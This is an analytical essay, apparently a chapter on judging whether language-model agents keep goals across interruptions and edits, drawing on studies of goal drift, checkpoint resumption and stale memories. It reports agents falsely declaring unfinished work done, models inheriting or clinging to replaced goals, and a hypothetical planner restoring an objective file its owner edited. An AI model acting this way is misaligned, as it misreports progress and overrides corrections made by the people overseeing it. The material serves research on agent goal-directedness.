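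The 200-module job can give a more lopsided result. Suppose a session could work on any of the 200 modules, so that a random guess scores ln(1/200) = −5.30, and the system always takes the first unticked line. Someone who assumes only the goal of finishing all 200 has no reason to favor any of the 80 unfinished modules, so module 121 gets a probability of 1/80 and the score is −4.38, a respectable 0.92 better than chance. The rule "takes the first unticked line" scores close to 0, which is 5.30 better than chance. A high MEG shows that a system is far from random, which a component-level description would also lead us to expect.

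A narrower goal, such as working through the list from the top, would close this gap, but it would then be unclear which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues had a similar problem in a grid world with a cliff, where they enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The best behaviour then scored lower against the true goal, because success was easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when their algorithm could choose the goal, because the best behaviour always headed for the nearest squares and so fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those.

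Rajcic and Søgaard regard ambiguity about goals as a basic problem for such measures. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of the system. A prediction contest only needs the fit, but the ambiguity still matters because 120 undisturbed sessions are equally consistent with wanting all modules in TypeScript, wanting all tests to pass and wanting every line ticked. Each of these goals needs its own entry in the contest, with its own predictions about edits.

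MEG can distinguish goal-keeping from record-following if the data include edits to the objective file. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for an agent that takes instructions, the target of the goal should include the instruction. In another invented example, an experimenter runs 100 copies of the job with an objective that covers 200 modules and 100 copies with one that covers 150. MEG is calculated for the decision whether to continue after module 150. The system always continues when the objective covers 200 modules and always stops when it covers 150. If the goal can refer only to the number of converted modules, no goal predicts this decision better than a coin flip, and MEG is 0. If the goal can also refer to the text of the objective file, MEG is 0.69. A goal-keeping system, which would continue in all 200 copies, would score 0.69 whether or not the goal could refer to the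 file.

Describing a system only by its goal can miss some of its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze did not significantly change its performance, which fits the idea that it was aiming for the square. The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. When two routes were equally short and only one passed the key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

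The goal of reaching the square gives no reason to prefer either route. Someone who knew about the attraction to keys and gave the route it favors a probability of 0.67 would score about −0.63 on the choice, compared with −0.69 for even odds. The gain is small and comes from hindsight, so a fair test would need new mazes, but a comparison with random choice doesn't measure this kind of gain.

### Agents and devices

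Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did compare a goal-seeking account with a mechanical one. Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the "agent" account, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of error. In the "device" account, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ different deterministic devices. Each account spreads its probability over all its agents or devices, and the two accounts start out equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent:

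P(agent | moves) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

*M*ₐ is the probability of the observed moves under the agent account, and *M*_d is their probability under the device account. Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each probability. This is the logarithmic score summed over all cases with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
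| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 if the goal can change, 92.1 if it can't |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The result for switching balloons is the most useful one here. An agent whose goal could change was by far the best of the three explanations, a device with no goal was second, and an agent with a fixed goal was the worst. If Orseau and colleagues had compared only the fixed-goal agent with the device, they would have concluded that the triangle was a device. Similarly, if goal-keeping scores poorly after an edit, some other intentional description may still do well. Record-following is also more specific than their switching agent, which may change its goal at any time for no stated reason. Under record-following, the goal changes when the file does, and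 the file determines the new goal.

The comparison has limits that matter for a system like the 200-module job. Orseau and colleagues explicitly leave out the design stance, the stance closest to a component-level description. Their devices are also very simple. Each reacts only to the cell in front of it, while the agent account uses the whole map and the position of every balloon. This fails the standard of equal information and puts the device account at a disadvantage on any path that depends on the map. A component-level description of a language model, which can refer to everything in the prompt, would be a much stronger alternative to the agent account.

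Orseau and colleagues noticed that their agent account doesn't count the computation needed to work out the best route to a goal. If the method penalized devices for computing time but not agents, almost everything might look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by counting the length of a goal's description twice when setting its initial probability. The correction is rough, but it follows the same reasoning as a limit on the predictors' time.

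Two of their informal examples show why the outcome can depend on the system. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe by its mechanism ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating") or by its goal ("keep the room close to the setting"). The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is equally reactive, since it picks moves without searching ahead, but its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The planner in the 200-module job resembles AlphaGo's network in this respect, and the harness around it resembles the thermostat.

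Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs that change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. They don't compare competing predictions. Their test requires full knowledge of how the internal states change. It doesn't account for saved effort, so it can't measure how useful the interpretation is for prediction.

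### Does the component-level description borrow intentional terms?

The component-level predictor might explain the expected stop at module 150 by writing that the model "reads the checklist and follows the instructions in it". If this description works only because it treats the model as an agent that reads and follows instructions, its success would count as a success for the intentional stance. Dennett made the related observation that engineers find it practically impossible to think clearly about very complex systems, such as a remote-controlled space probe, without treating them as wanting and believing things.

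Words for beliefs and wishes can often be replaced with measurements. Dennett did something similar in *True Believers* with the supposed beliefs of a thermostat. Since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, he rewrote its beliefs with letters: the *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and if the device wants the *A* to be more *F*, it should do *K*. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. For the language model, the component-level predictor might write that input of type *F* led to output of type *K* in 94 of 100 trials (an invented figure). Type *F* is a checklist with unticked lines and a certain prompt, and type *K* is a command that converts the module on the first unticked line. This statement attributes no beliefs or wishes to anything, and it still predicts the conversion of module 121.

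The replacement works less well after an edit. The new objective might read "leave the last fifty modules alone", "150 is enough" or "the client cancelled the rest", and somebody has to decide whether these are the same type of input. No practical rule about letters and spaces can decide this, so the predictor has to understand the sentences and, for an untried wording, fall back on asking what a cooperative reader would do. The objection is therefore right for single calls.

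Even if the component-level predictor freely uses intentional words for individual calls, its description contains no goal that lasts from one call to the next. Nothing in the harness code, the prompt or the figures on single responses implies that the system will look for an objective that somebody has replaced. The comparison with the goal-keeping hypothesis is therefore still meaningful.

The comparison between the component-level predictor and record-following is harder to interpret. If the component-level predictor treats each call as the act of a cooperative reader, it is effectively record-following with added knowledge of the harness and the model's habits. A better score would then show that this extra knowledge is useful, but it would not be evidence against the intentional stance.

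Entering two component-level descriptions is one way to measure how much the borrowed terms contribute. A strict version would use only measured frequencies for input types defined before the edit, so it would have to spread its probability widely for an unfamiliar sentence. A free version could interpret the sentence without that restriction. If the strict version gave 0.40 to a stop at module 150 and the free one gave 0.80 (again, invented numbers), and the system stopped there, the free version would score 0.69 higher. That difference would be the predictive gain from taking the intentional stance towards a single call.

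## Resumption after an interruption, by the same planner or another

For an ordinary interruption of the 200-module job, the goal-keeping, record-following and component-level predictors all predicted that work would resume at module 121. The component-level predictor added only that something has to restart the harness. This addition seems minor when every file has survived, but it matters more when a crash destroys part of the record, when the software repeats finished steps, or when a different model takes over and makes its own inferences from the record.

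### What a system saves

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save an agent's state so that the agent can return to an earlier point, and sorted them by what a restart restores. They use "framework" for the software that runs an agent's workflow, which has the same function as a harness.

| Kind of saved state | What a restart brings back | What it leaves out | Examples |
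|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The conversation, the position in the workflow, outputs of finished tasks, pending steps | Project files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace | The project's files | Program memory, running services, files outside the project | Cline, Hermes |
| Whole machine | The file system, program memory and running programs | Anything on other computers | E2B |

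The 200-module job depends on workspace state. Git restores the modules, the checklist and the tests. The conversation about module 121 is lost, but this matters little because every session starts with an empty context. If only framework state survived, the next session would have the record of a long conversation about 120 converted modules, but the folder wouldn't contain them. If a snapshot of the whole machine is restored, the harness continues from the moment of the snapshot, so no new session has to read anything.

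The systems also save at different moments. LangGraph saves after each step of a workflow, Hermes saves just before it changes a file, and E2B saves only when the developer's code requests it. Cline lets users restore the files, the task history or both. A user who restores only the files leaves the model with a task history that describes work no longer in the folder.

Even with the right state on disk, the software may run finished steps again. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared the documentation of several agent frameworks with their behaviour, using test programs with no language model. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated completed steps that had effects outside the program. LangGraph 1.2.9 ran each finished step only once if the run had paused for a person's answer, but it repeated recorded work after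 the operating system killed the process. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph 1.x couldn't resume at all.

A repeated step wastes a few minutes on module 57 of the 200-module job, but a system that pays invoices could pay the same one twice. Someone who treats the invoice system as a rational agent would expect it to remember its payments, and couldn't tell from its goal that this depends on whether the run paused or crashed. Someone predicting from the system's components needs to know the framework, its version and the type of interruption.

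### Removing one part at a time

An agent that sends a payment request and receives only a timeout has a problem that no amount of reasoning can solve. The payment may have gone through before the connection failed, in which case a retry would pay twice, or it may never have happened, in which case the agent should try again. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity. Two histories *h* and *h′* are ambiguous in this way if

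Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅

Γ(*h*) is everything the agent can observe after history *h*, and *A*(*h*) is the set of safe next actions. The agent observes the same thing whether or not the payment happened, but no action is safe in both cases. A stronger model might guess better, but it couldn't guarantee the right choice. A designer can give the agent a way to check whether the payment happened, so that the observations differ, or make one action safe in both cases, for example by numbering each request so that the server ignores duplicates.

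Wang then tested what happens when an agent loses one such aid. Each test compared pairs of runs that had the same task, starting state, failure and model, and differed only in what the agent's tools offered. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one test, a brief interruption cut off a tool call. Some agents had resumable calls, which keep a fixed identifier so that an agent can return to them later. Across 72 matched pairs, every run with this feature recovered and every run without it failed. In the other test, the failure erased what the running process held in memory. Some agents also had durable state, a copy of the call's progress stored outside the process. Removing durable state had the same effect on recovery in another 72 pairs. The results were the same for all three models.

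Wang chose each failure so that the missing part would matter, and ran most of the tests in artificial environments. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often real systems fail like this, but they do show how much knowing the parts can improve predictions. Each test contains 144 runs, half of which recovered. Someone who knows only that the agent wants to finish its task has to give every run the same chance of recovery. The best choice is 0.5, which gives an average logarithmic score of −0.69. Someone who also knows which runs lack the crucial part could give the right outcome a probability of 0.99 every time and score −0.01.

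An intentional predictor with the same list of parts could do as well, by reasoning that an agent can't return to a call it can't identify. But its predictions would then depend almost entirely on the list, since the agent wants to continue in every run.

### Restarting a day-long run

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave each agent the code and data from a recent machine-learning paper, with the paper's own method removed, and asked it to invent a method that beat the older ones. Network failures, rate limits and crashed machines inevitably interrupted the 12- to 24-hour runs, so the researchers often had to restart agents. A plain restart would have lost the agent's understanding of the code, its experimental findings and its plan, so they had to save the conversation as well as the files.

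The researchers used a different method to resume each of three agents. For their own agent, which used GPT-5, they saved the whole conversation after every turn and rebuilt it on restart, first deleting any command at the end that had no result because it might confuse the model. Claude Code's own resume function didn't work reliably at the time, so they pasted the old conversation into the new prompt, cutting it to 140,000 characters if necessary. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sometimes opened a new conversation after its retries had failed, without reporting an error. The researchers wrote a monitor that shut Codex down when this happened so they could restart it with the old conversation.

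The agent's behavior in the Codex case is hard to predict from its goal. The agent had lost most of what it had learned, even though the model, the task and the files stayed the same and the program was still running.

The GPT-5 agent also had planned interruptions. When its conversation reached about 140,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it wrote a summary of its progress, its approach and its next steps. The software then cleared the conversation and restarted the agent with the original task and every summary so far. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose this limit by trial and error. At 120,000 tokens, the interruptions were frequent enough to disrupt the work, and above 150,000, the model's recall worsened and its output contained more fabrications.

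The researchers took the GPT-5 agent's best run on each of the five tasks and resumed it with another 12 hours and another $10 of model use. The results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. Performance had usually levelled off after about nine hours of the original runs, so the restart probably did not cause the lack of improvement. Anyone who predicts that an agent "will continue" should say whether they mean more activity or more progress.

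Agents could also miss an interruption to their own experiments. In one run, the agent sent more than 55 messages to check on a stalled training job while the log kept showing the same line. In another, it saw three empty logs, concluded that the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to an agent every relevant truth that its experience has made available. In the first run, the unchanging log was available to the agent for ten minutes, but it behaved as if the job were still making progress.

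### Continuing from somebody else's mistake

A restart can restore an error along with everything else. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 points at which an agent had just made a mistake with a lasting effect. For example, an agent might have turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a success message. The study restored the environment and the conversation at each point and had 12 models continue. Most continuations started from another model's history, so the study tests takeover as well as resumption.

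Each model tried every checkpoint in its test environments four times: once with no help, once with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, once with the location of that action, and once with a repair plan. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, damaging nothing else and finishing the task. In the environments with a simulated user, the model also had to meet other requirements, such as telling the user about the error and following the service's rules.

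| | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, error fixed | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| All 12 models, error fixed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All 12 models, complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol had the highest rate of complete recovery in every column. Some failures were unavoidable, because 15 errors were impossible to fix and the researchers found no fix for another 57. They successfully repaired the remaining 57 themselves. In the environment with scripted user requests, the models fixed 10 of 228 such errors without help and 70 when given a plan. Giving them a notice or the error's location made almost no difference.

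This result fits poorly with the goal-keeping hypothesis. An agent that wants the user's request done properly has a reason to repair the damage once it learns exactly which of its actions went wrong. Most models continued the task without repairing the error, although some could repair it when they had a plan. The record-following hypothesis fits better, since a model that mainly works on the next item in its record would leave an earlier mistake uncorrected. But a notice of the error is also part of the record, and a careful record-follower would have acted on it.

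The models differed greatly. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs on telecom and banking tasks, and no other model did so in more than 6%. A predictor would need to know which model was taking over to anticipate this difference.

The usual measure of success can miss these failures. Of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own tests in AppWorld, an environment of simulated personal apps, 40 left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues didn't compare models that continued their own history with models that continued another's, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the takeover itself.

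### When a later session calls the job finished

Work can also stop early without a crash. According to a summary of Anthropic's article on its early long-running agents, later sessions saw the existing progress and declared a half-built product done. Agents also often marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

In the 200-module job, this would happen if a planner opened a folder with 120 tidy TypeScript modules and concluded that the conversion was done. The goal-keeping hypothesis predicts that the planner won't make this mistake, because the objective still covers 200 modules. Record-following predicts the mistake only if the unfinished part of the record is easy to miss. The 80 unticked lines make that unlikely here, but the mistake would be more likely if the folder held finished code and no list.

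The effect of the mistake depends on when the harness stops. If it stops only when every test passes, the false announcement wastes one session, and the next session can find the unticked lines. If it stops whenever the model reports that it is done, the job ends with 80 modules unconverted. The line of code that ends the loop shows which case applies.

Wang also tested agents with a tool that sometimes reported success when the task had failed, or failure when it had succeeded. Letting the agent check the actual result reduced wrong final reports by 28 percentage points over 144 matched pairs. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid these errors without the check. By contrast, all three models had failed completely without resumable calls or durable state, because better judgement can't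 recreate a lost identifier.

### A successor in a trading simulation

When a different model takes over, we also have to predict what goal it will work toward. The best evidence comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulation for studying goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. The agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment firm, Apex Capital, and trades once per simulated quarter. Its system prompt contains a goal, such as maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. The profitable stocks are the polluting ones, so the agent can't pursue both goals at once.

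Arike and colleagues then applied pressure without ever giving a contrary order. An agent told to maximize profit received emails from stakeholders about the environment, and if it gave in, it read news articles praising the change. They judged the agents by their trades alone, citing Dennett's intentional stance as justification. Their main score, drift, measures how much pressure reduces the share of available money that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2.

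The researchers tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted to some degree. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the goal of profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was emissions, so pressure caused drift whichever goal the agent had. A more forceful prompt, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every model. The researchers found signs that drift came from imitation, as the agents became more likely to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions as the conversation grew longer.

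Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and then had them take over from an older one. They measured drift in each quarter *t* as

drift(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*

*S* is the money in stocks that fit the goal in the system prompt, *M* is the money in stocks that don't, and *T* is the total budget. When the whole budget is invested in these stocks, the score is the share in stocks that don't fit the goal, so a portfolio with 40% in them scores 0.4. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that drifts and then corrects itself can return to 0.

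When working alone under pressure for 30 quarters, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed zero or almost zero drift. The newer models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. On this evidence, anyone could have accurately predicted from the goal in the prompt which kind of stock these models would buy.

For the takeover test, the researchers took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from profit toward low emissions. Each newer model received that conversation and traded for ten more quarters, still under instructions to maximize profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning adopted the drift and usually increased it. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini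 consistently pursued profit.

In the table of predictions for the 200-module job, goal-keeping implied that a successor would correct any drift from the objective. Most models didn't correct drift reliably, although the objective was at the top of their context and each could follow it when working alone. The results varied a good deal from run to run. Every successor also started from the same GPT-4o-mini conversation, so a different conversation might have changed the figures.

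The wording of the prompt explained some of the drift. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence clarifying that the goal covered money already invested as well as new money. Without that sentence, even GPT-5-mini didn't follow the goal perfectly after a takeover.

### Old holdings

Another version of the test gave the agent two goals in sequence. It had to minimize emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, then immediately switch to pursuing profit. Nobody told it when the switch was due. GPT-4o-mini traded through the first phase, which lasted 16 or 32 quarters, and for ten quarters after the switch was due. Then a newer model took over for another ten.

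After the 32-quarter version, only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero. After the 16-quarter version, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning also did. Most of the other models correctly identified maximizing profit as their current goal and invested each new quarterly budget accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

Qwen3-235B did something similar without a takeover. In one run it correctly identified the second phase and named two of its stocks as "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them, reasoning that it had no explicit order to sell, although the system prompt told it to put its whole budget, including earlier investments, into the right stocks.

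A successor that fails in this way scores much like one that has adopted the wrong goal. Suppose the budget is the same every quarter and prices never change. After the 32-quarter phase and ten more quarters, GPT-4o-mini would have put 42 quarterly budgets into low-emission stocks. A successor that put ten new budgets into profitable stocks and sold nothing would end with 42 of 52 budgets in the wrong stocks, a drift of 0.81. With the 16-quarter phase, it would end with 26 of 36, a drift of 0.72. Drift was higher after the longer phase for most models, and this arithmetic may explain some of the difference.

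Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as goal drift because the prompt explicitly covered them. For prediction, treating new purchases and old holdings separately is more useful. The prediction that the successor will pursue profit is correct for the purchases but not for the holdings. The holdings are part of the world state and preserve the effect of the earlier goal even when the current planner has identified the new one.

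### Reversing the goal

In the last test, each model took over from itself. After it had traded for profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions. They left the rest of the conversation unchanged and let the model continue for ten quarters without announcing the change. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten quarters was above 0.8.

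The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run its output described its earlier actions as "the complete opposite of my mandate".

Qwen kept pursuing the original goal after somebody had replaced it. The earlier takeover test suggests a simpler explanation for this than goal-keeping.

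| | Takeover from GPT-4o-mini | Reversal of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | Profit | Profit |
| Goal now in the prompt | Profit | Low emissions |
| Earlier trades in the conversation | Drifting to low emissions | Profit |
| Qwen3-235B pursued | Low emissions | Profit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, pursued | Low emissions | Low emissions |
| GPT-5.1 pursued | Profit | Low emissions |

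Qwen continued the pattern of the earlier trades in both tests. If it had been keeping the original goal, it would have returned to pursuing profit in the takeover. GPT-5.1 followed the current prompt both times, as the record-following hypothesis would predict if the prompt counts as the record. Gemini followed the earlier trades in one test and the prompt in the other, so none of these simple rules fits its behavior.

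The record-following hypothesis doesn't specify which part of the record the planner will follow when the parts disagree. The prompt and the earlier trades were both in the context, and models differed in which one they acted on.

As a rough measure, a predictor who gives a 90% chance to the goal in the current prompt is right in three of the six cases in the table, for an average log score of −1.20. Giving 90% to the original goal instead is right in two cases and scores −1.57. A 50% forecast would score −0.69. The scores depend on which models are included. Adding GPT-5-mini, which followed the prompt both times, raises the first score to −0.93, which is still worse than a 50% forecast. To do better, a predictor has to know which model is taking over.

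### How well a model's record predicts its next takeover

A table of past behaviour is easy to fit after the event, so it needs to be tested on new cases. Menon and colleagues tried a short test that might have replaced long simulations. They put the profit goal in the system prompt and the emissions goal in a user message after it, then counted how often each model kept to the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so every time, and Qwen3-235B came next. But obedience to the system prompt in this test was a poor guide to the models' other results. Qwen was among the models that drifted most after a takeover, while the Gemini models, which usually obeyed the user's message, did better in several of the other tests.

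In a second simulation, the model manages the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its instructions are to put insured patients first, and the pressure is to go by medical need. Drift is the share of possible patient pairs that are in the wrong order. Under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of GPT-4o-mini's drift, although the trading results suggested that Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning would as well. In the goal-switching version, neither Qwen nor Gemini recovered fully.

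Knowledge of the particular model therefore partly carried over, more so for Qwen than for Gemini. The researchers suggest that the hospital task was easier because it mostly involves sorting, and that its conversations may also have been shorter. A component-level predictor would need to know the task and the length of the record as well as the model, whereas the goal-based prediction that a successor will keep working toward some goal can still be stated in one sentence.

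Newer models may behave differently. GPT-5.1, the most reliable model in the drift study, dates from 2025. The later GPT-6.1-sol did much better than the other models in Dokme and colleagues' test, but that test measured whether models repaired inherited errors and did not involve a change of goal.

In all these takeovers, the successor received the earlier model's entire conversation in its context, including the reasoning behind each trade, as though it had written the text itself. A model that takes over the 200-module job would start with an empty context and read an objective, a checklist and some Git messages. With no long series of past decisions to imitate, it might be less likely to inherit drift. It would still find 120 finished modules in the folder. If the earlier model had begun to cut corners in them, its successor would have to notice this from the code and decide to redo work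 that the checklist shows as done, much as the traders had to decide to sell stocks already in the portfolio.

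## What happens when the stored goal is edited

Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in trading models' prompts but left the models' earlier trades in the conversation. Some models followed the new prompt, and others continued the old pattern. Stored files can conflict in the same way. If someone cuts the 200-module job to 150 modules during the pause after module 120, they have to change several records, and a later session may read any record they miss.

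The system could respond in four ways.

| Outcome | Mechanism | In the 200-module job |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The planner reads the new goal and acts on it | Conversion stops after module 150 |
| Repair | The planner notices that the records disagree, trusts the old version and changes the others back | The objective file covers 200 modules again |
| Acting on old traces | The planner works from a record that still reflects the old goal and doesn't compare it with the new one | A session converts module 151 while the objective file still covers 150 |
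| Objection | The planner identifies the change and openly opposes or questions it | A session writes to the owner, and perhaps stops work |

If a session converts module 151, an observer can't immediately tell whether the planner is repairing the record or acting on old traces. The observer has to check whether the objective file has changed back and whether the session's output mentions a conflict. The goal-keeping hypothesis predicts repair, or at least an objection, so it shouldn't get credit if the system converts all 200 modules only because nobody cleaned up the checklist. The earlier worked example treated restoring the objective and converting all 200 modules as one outcome, but a test with a partial edit should list them separately.

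### Three edits to the same job

In the smallest edit, somebody changes the objective file to cover only modules 1 to 150 but leaves the checklist and tests unchanged. The next 30 sessions convert modules 121 to 150, which belong to both versions of the goal. Unless the system comments on the mismatch during one of these sessions, an observer cannot tell from them which version it is following.

The conflict starts to matter in the session after module 150, when the objective is complete but the checklist has 50 lines left. What the model does next depends on which record it relies on. It could stop, or it could convert module 151 because that is the next line. If it compares the two records, it could restore the old objective, or it could finish the edit by deleting the 50 lines and their tests. Deleting them would count as adopting the edited objective, although it takes the same investigation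 as restoring the old one.

A Git message such as "client cancelled the last 50" would probably lead the model to accept the new objective. But the fixed prompt directs the model only to the latest messages. If that means the last 20, the explanation drops out of the context after 20 sessions, ten sessions before the conflict matters. A predictor who knew only the system's goal would have no reason to expect this.

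The 50 old tests also keep the harness opening sessions after module 150. Suppose that each of these sessions has a 5% chance of converting module 151 (an invented figure), and that each starts afresh from the same folder until one of them changes it. The probability that at least one of *n* sessions converts the module is therefore

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Over 50 sessions, the chance that at least one converts module 151 is 92%. The session that converts it also marks it as done, so later sessions find a project that has already gone past 150. To an outsider, the system would seem to have kept returning to its old goal until it succeeded, even though each session had a 95% chance of leaving module 151 alone.

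If the editor also deletes the last 50 tests, the harness stops after module 150, so there is no later session that could act on the 50 leftover lines in the checklist. An observer would record this as adoption, though no session had to choose between the objective and the checklist. If the harness ran until the checklist was complete, the leftover lines would keep it running.

In the most thorough edit, somebody changes every trace of the old goal: the objective, the checklist, the tests, any notes from earlier sessions, and the Git history, which now describes a project that only ever covered 150 modules. Modules 151 to 200 stay in the folder as JavaScript because the program needs them. The next session receives the same input as it would if the project had always covered 150 modules, so a stateless model has to respond the same way, apart from chance. It might suggest converting the other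 50 modules for consistency, but it would be just as likely to suggest this if the project had never included them.

A stateless planner can restore an old goal, or object to losing it, only if the edit is incomplete. This follows from the meaning of "stateless" and needs no experiment. By contrast, an engineer who had worked on the job for months would still remember the 200 modules after colleagues had rewritten every file. The argument assumes that nobody has trained the model on the project and that the editor found every record of the old goal, which is difficult when there are backups, logs on other computers and emails from the client.

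### Records that nobody withdrew

Partial edits are probably the usual case, so it matters how well language models handle outdated records. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Both remarks appear within a long history of unrelated conversations, and each model answers three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day. The third mentions neither remark but depends on the current situation, such as a request for a plan for this week's commute.

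Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly. When both remarks were about the same fact, it got 92% of direct questions right and 71% of questions that mentioned neither remark, but only 30% of questions worded as if the old fact were still true. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76%, 39% and 4% on the same three kinds of question. A model can therefore recognise that a record is out of date when someone asks about it, and still act on that record. An unticked line for module 151 resembles the third kind of question, because it lists the conversion as still to do.

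The 200-module job is easier because a rewritten objective file is a fairly explicit correction, whereas Chao and colleagues deliberately excluded explicit corrections. Their models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

The software that manages the memory can preserve the conflict. In LightMem, one of the memory systems Chao and colleagues tested, the old remark was among the top three entries recalled in 60.5% of cases when the new one arrived. But the system flagged only 3.3% of these old entries for an update, so both versions usually stayed in the memory. The researchers then built a prototype that checks which older entries are still valid as each new remark arrives. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model in both cases, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% without a memory system to 68.0% with the prototype. Knowing what the software does with old entries,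 as well as which model reads them, therefore helps predict the effect of an edit.

A leftover record can also make an agent look persistent. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines a shopping agent whose memory included a workflow for turning to the next page of results until a "suitable item" appeared. The workflow didn't define "suitable", so it gave the agent no signal to stop. Removing it increased the number of successful purchases and reduced the average number of steps for both models tested. GPT-5.4-mini still succeeded in only 14 of 50 attempts afterwards, so the workflow was only part of the problem. Still, deleting this one memory entry reduced the page-turning, which an observer might have explained as a desire to see every product.

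### Changing the record back

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested what remains after someone edits an agent's self-description and then undoes the edit. The self-description was a short text that accompanied every task, and the agent also had a memory of earlier conversations. The edit replaced an instruction to give careful answers that were open about uncertainty with one to give short, decisive answers with few caveats.

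GPT-4.1-mini then gave advice on five tasks, such as whether to install an urgent security patch despite incomplete data and whether to approve a contract with a vague clause. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several traits, including how closely it matched the decisive style.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
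|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Collected under the edited description | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original again | Kept from the edited period | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam restored the original text. Tallam reports the residue as a ratio:

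(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the change remained after the reversal. If a person did this, we might say they had come to like their new style and were reluctant to give it up.

The contents of the memory suggest a simpler explanation. While the edited description was in place, the agent repeatedly received messages from a user whose team hated long analysis, wanted few caveats and rewarded people who moved quickly. In one message, the user asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent decided which of these exchanges to store. After the reversal, its input contained both an instruction to be careful and records of a user who wanted speed. A cooperative reader who gave some weight to both would score between 2.0 and 7.0.

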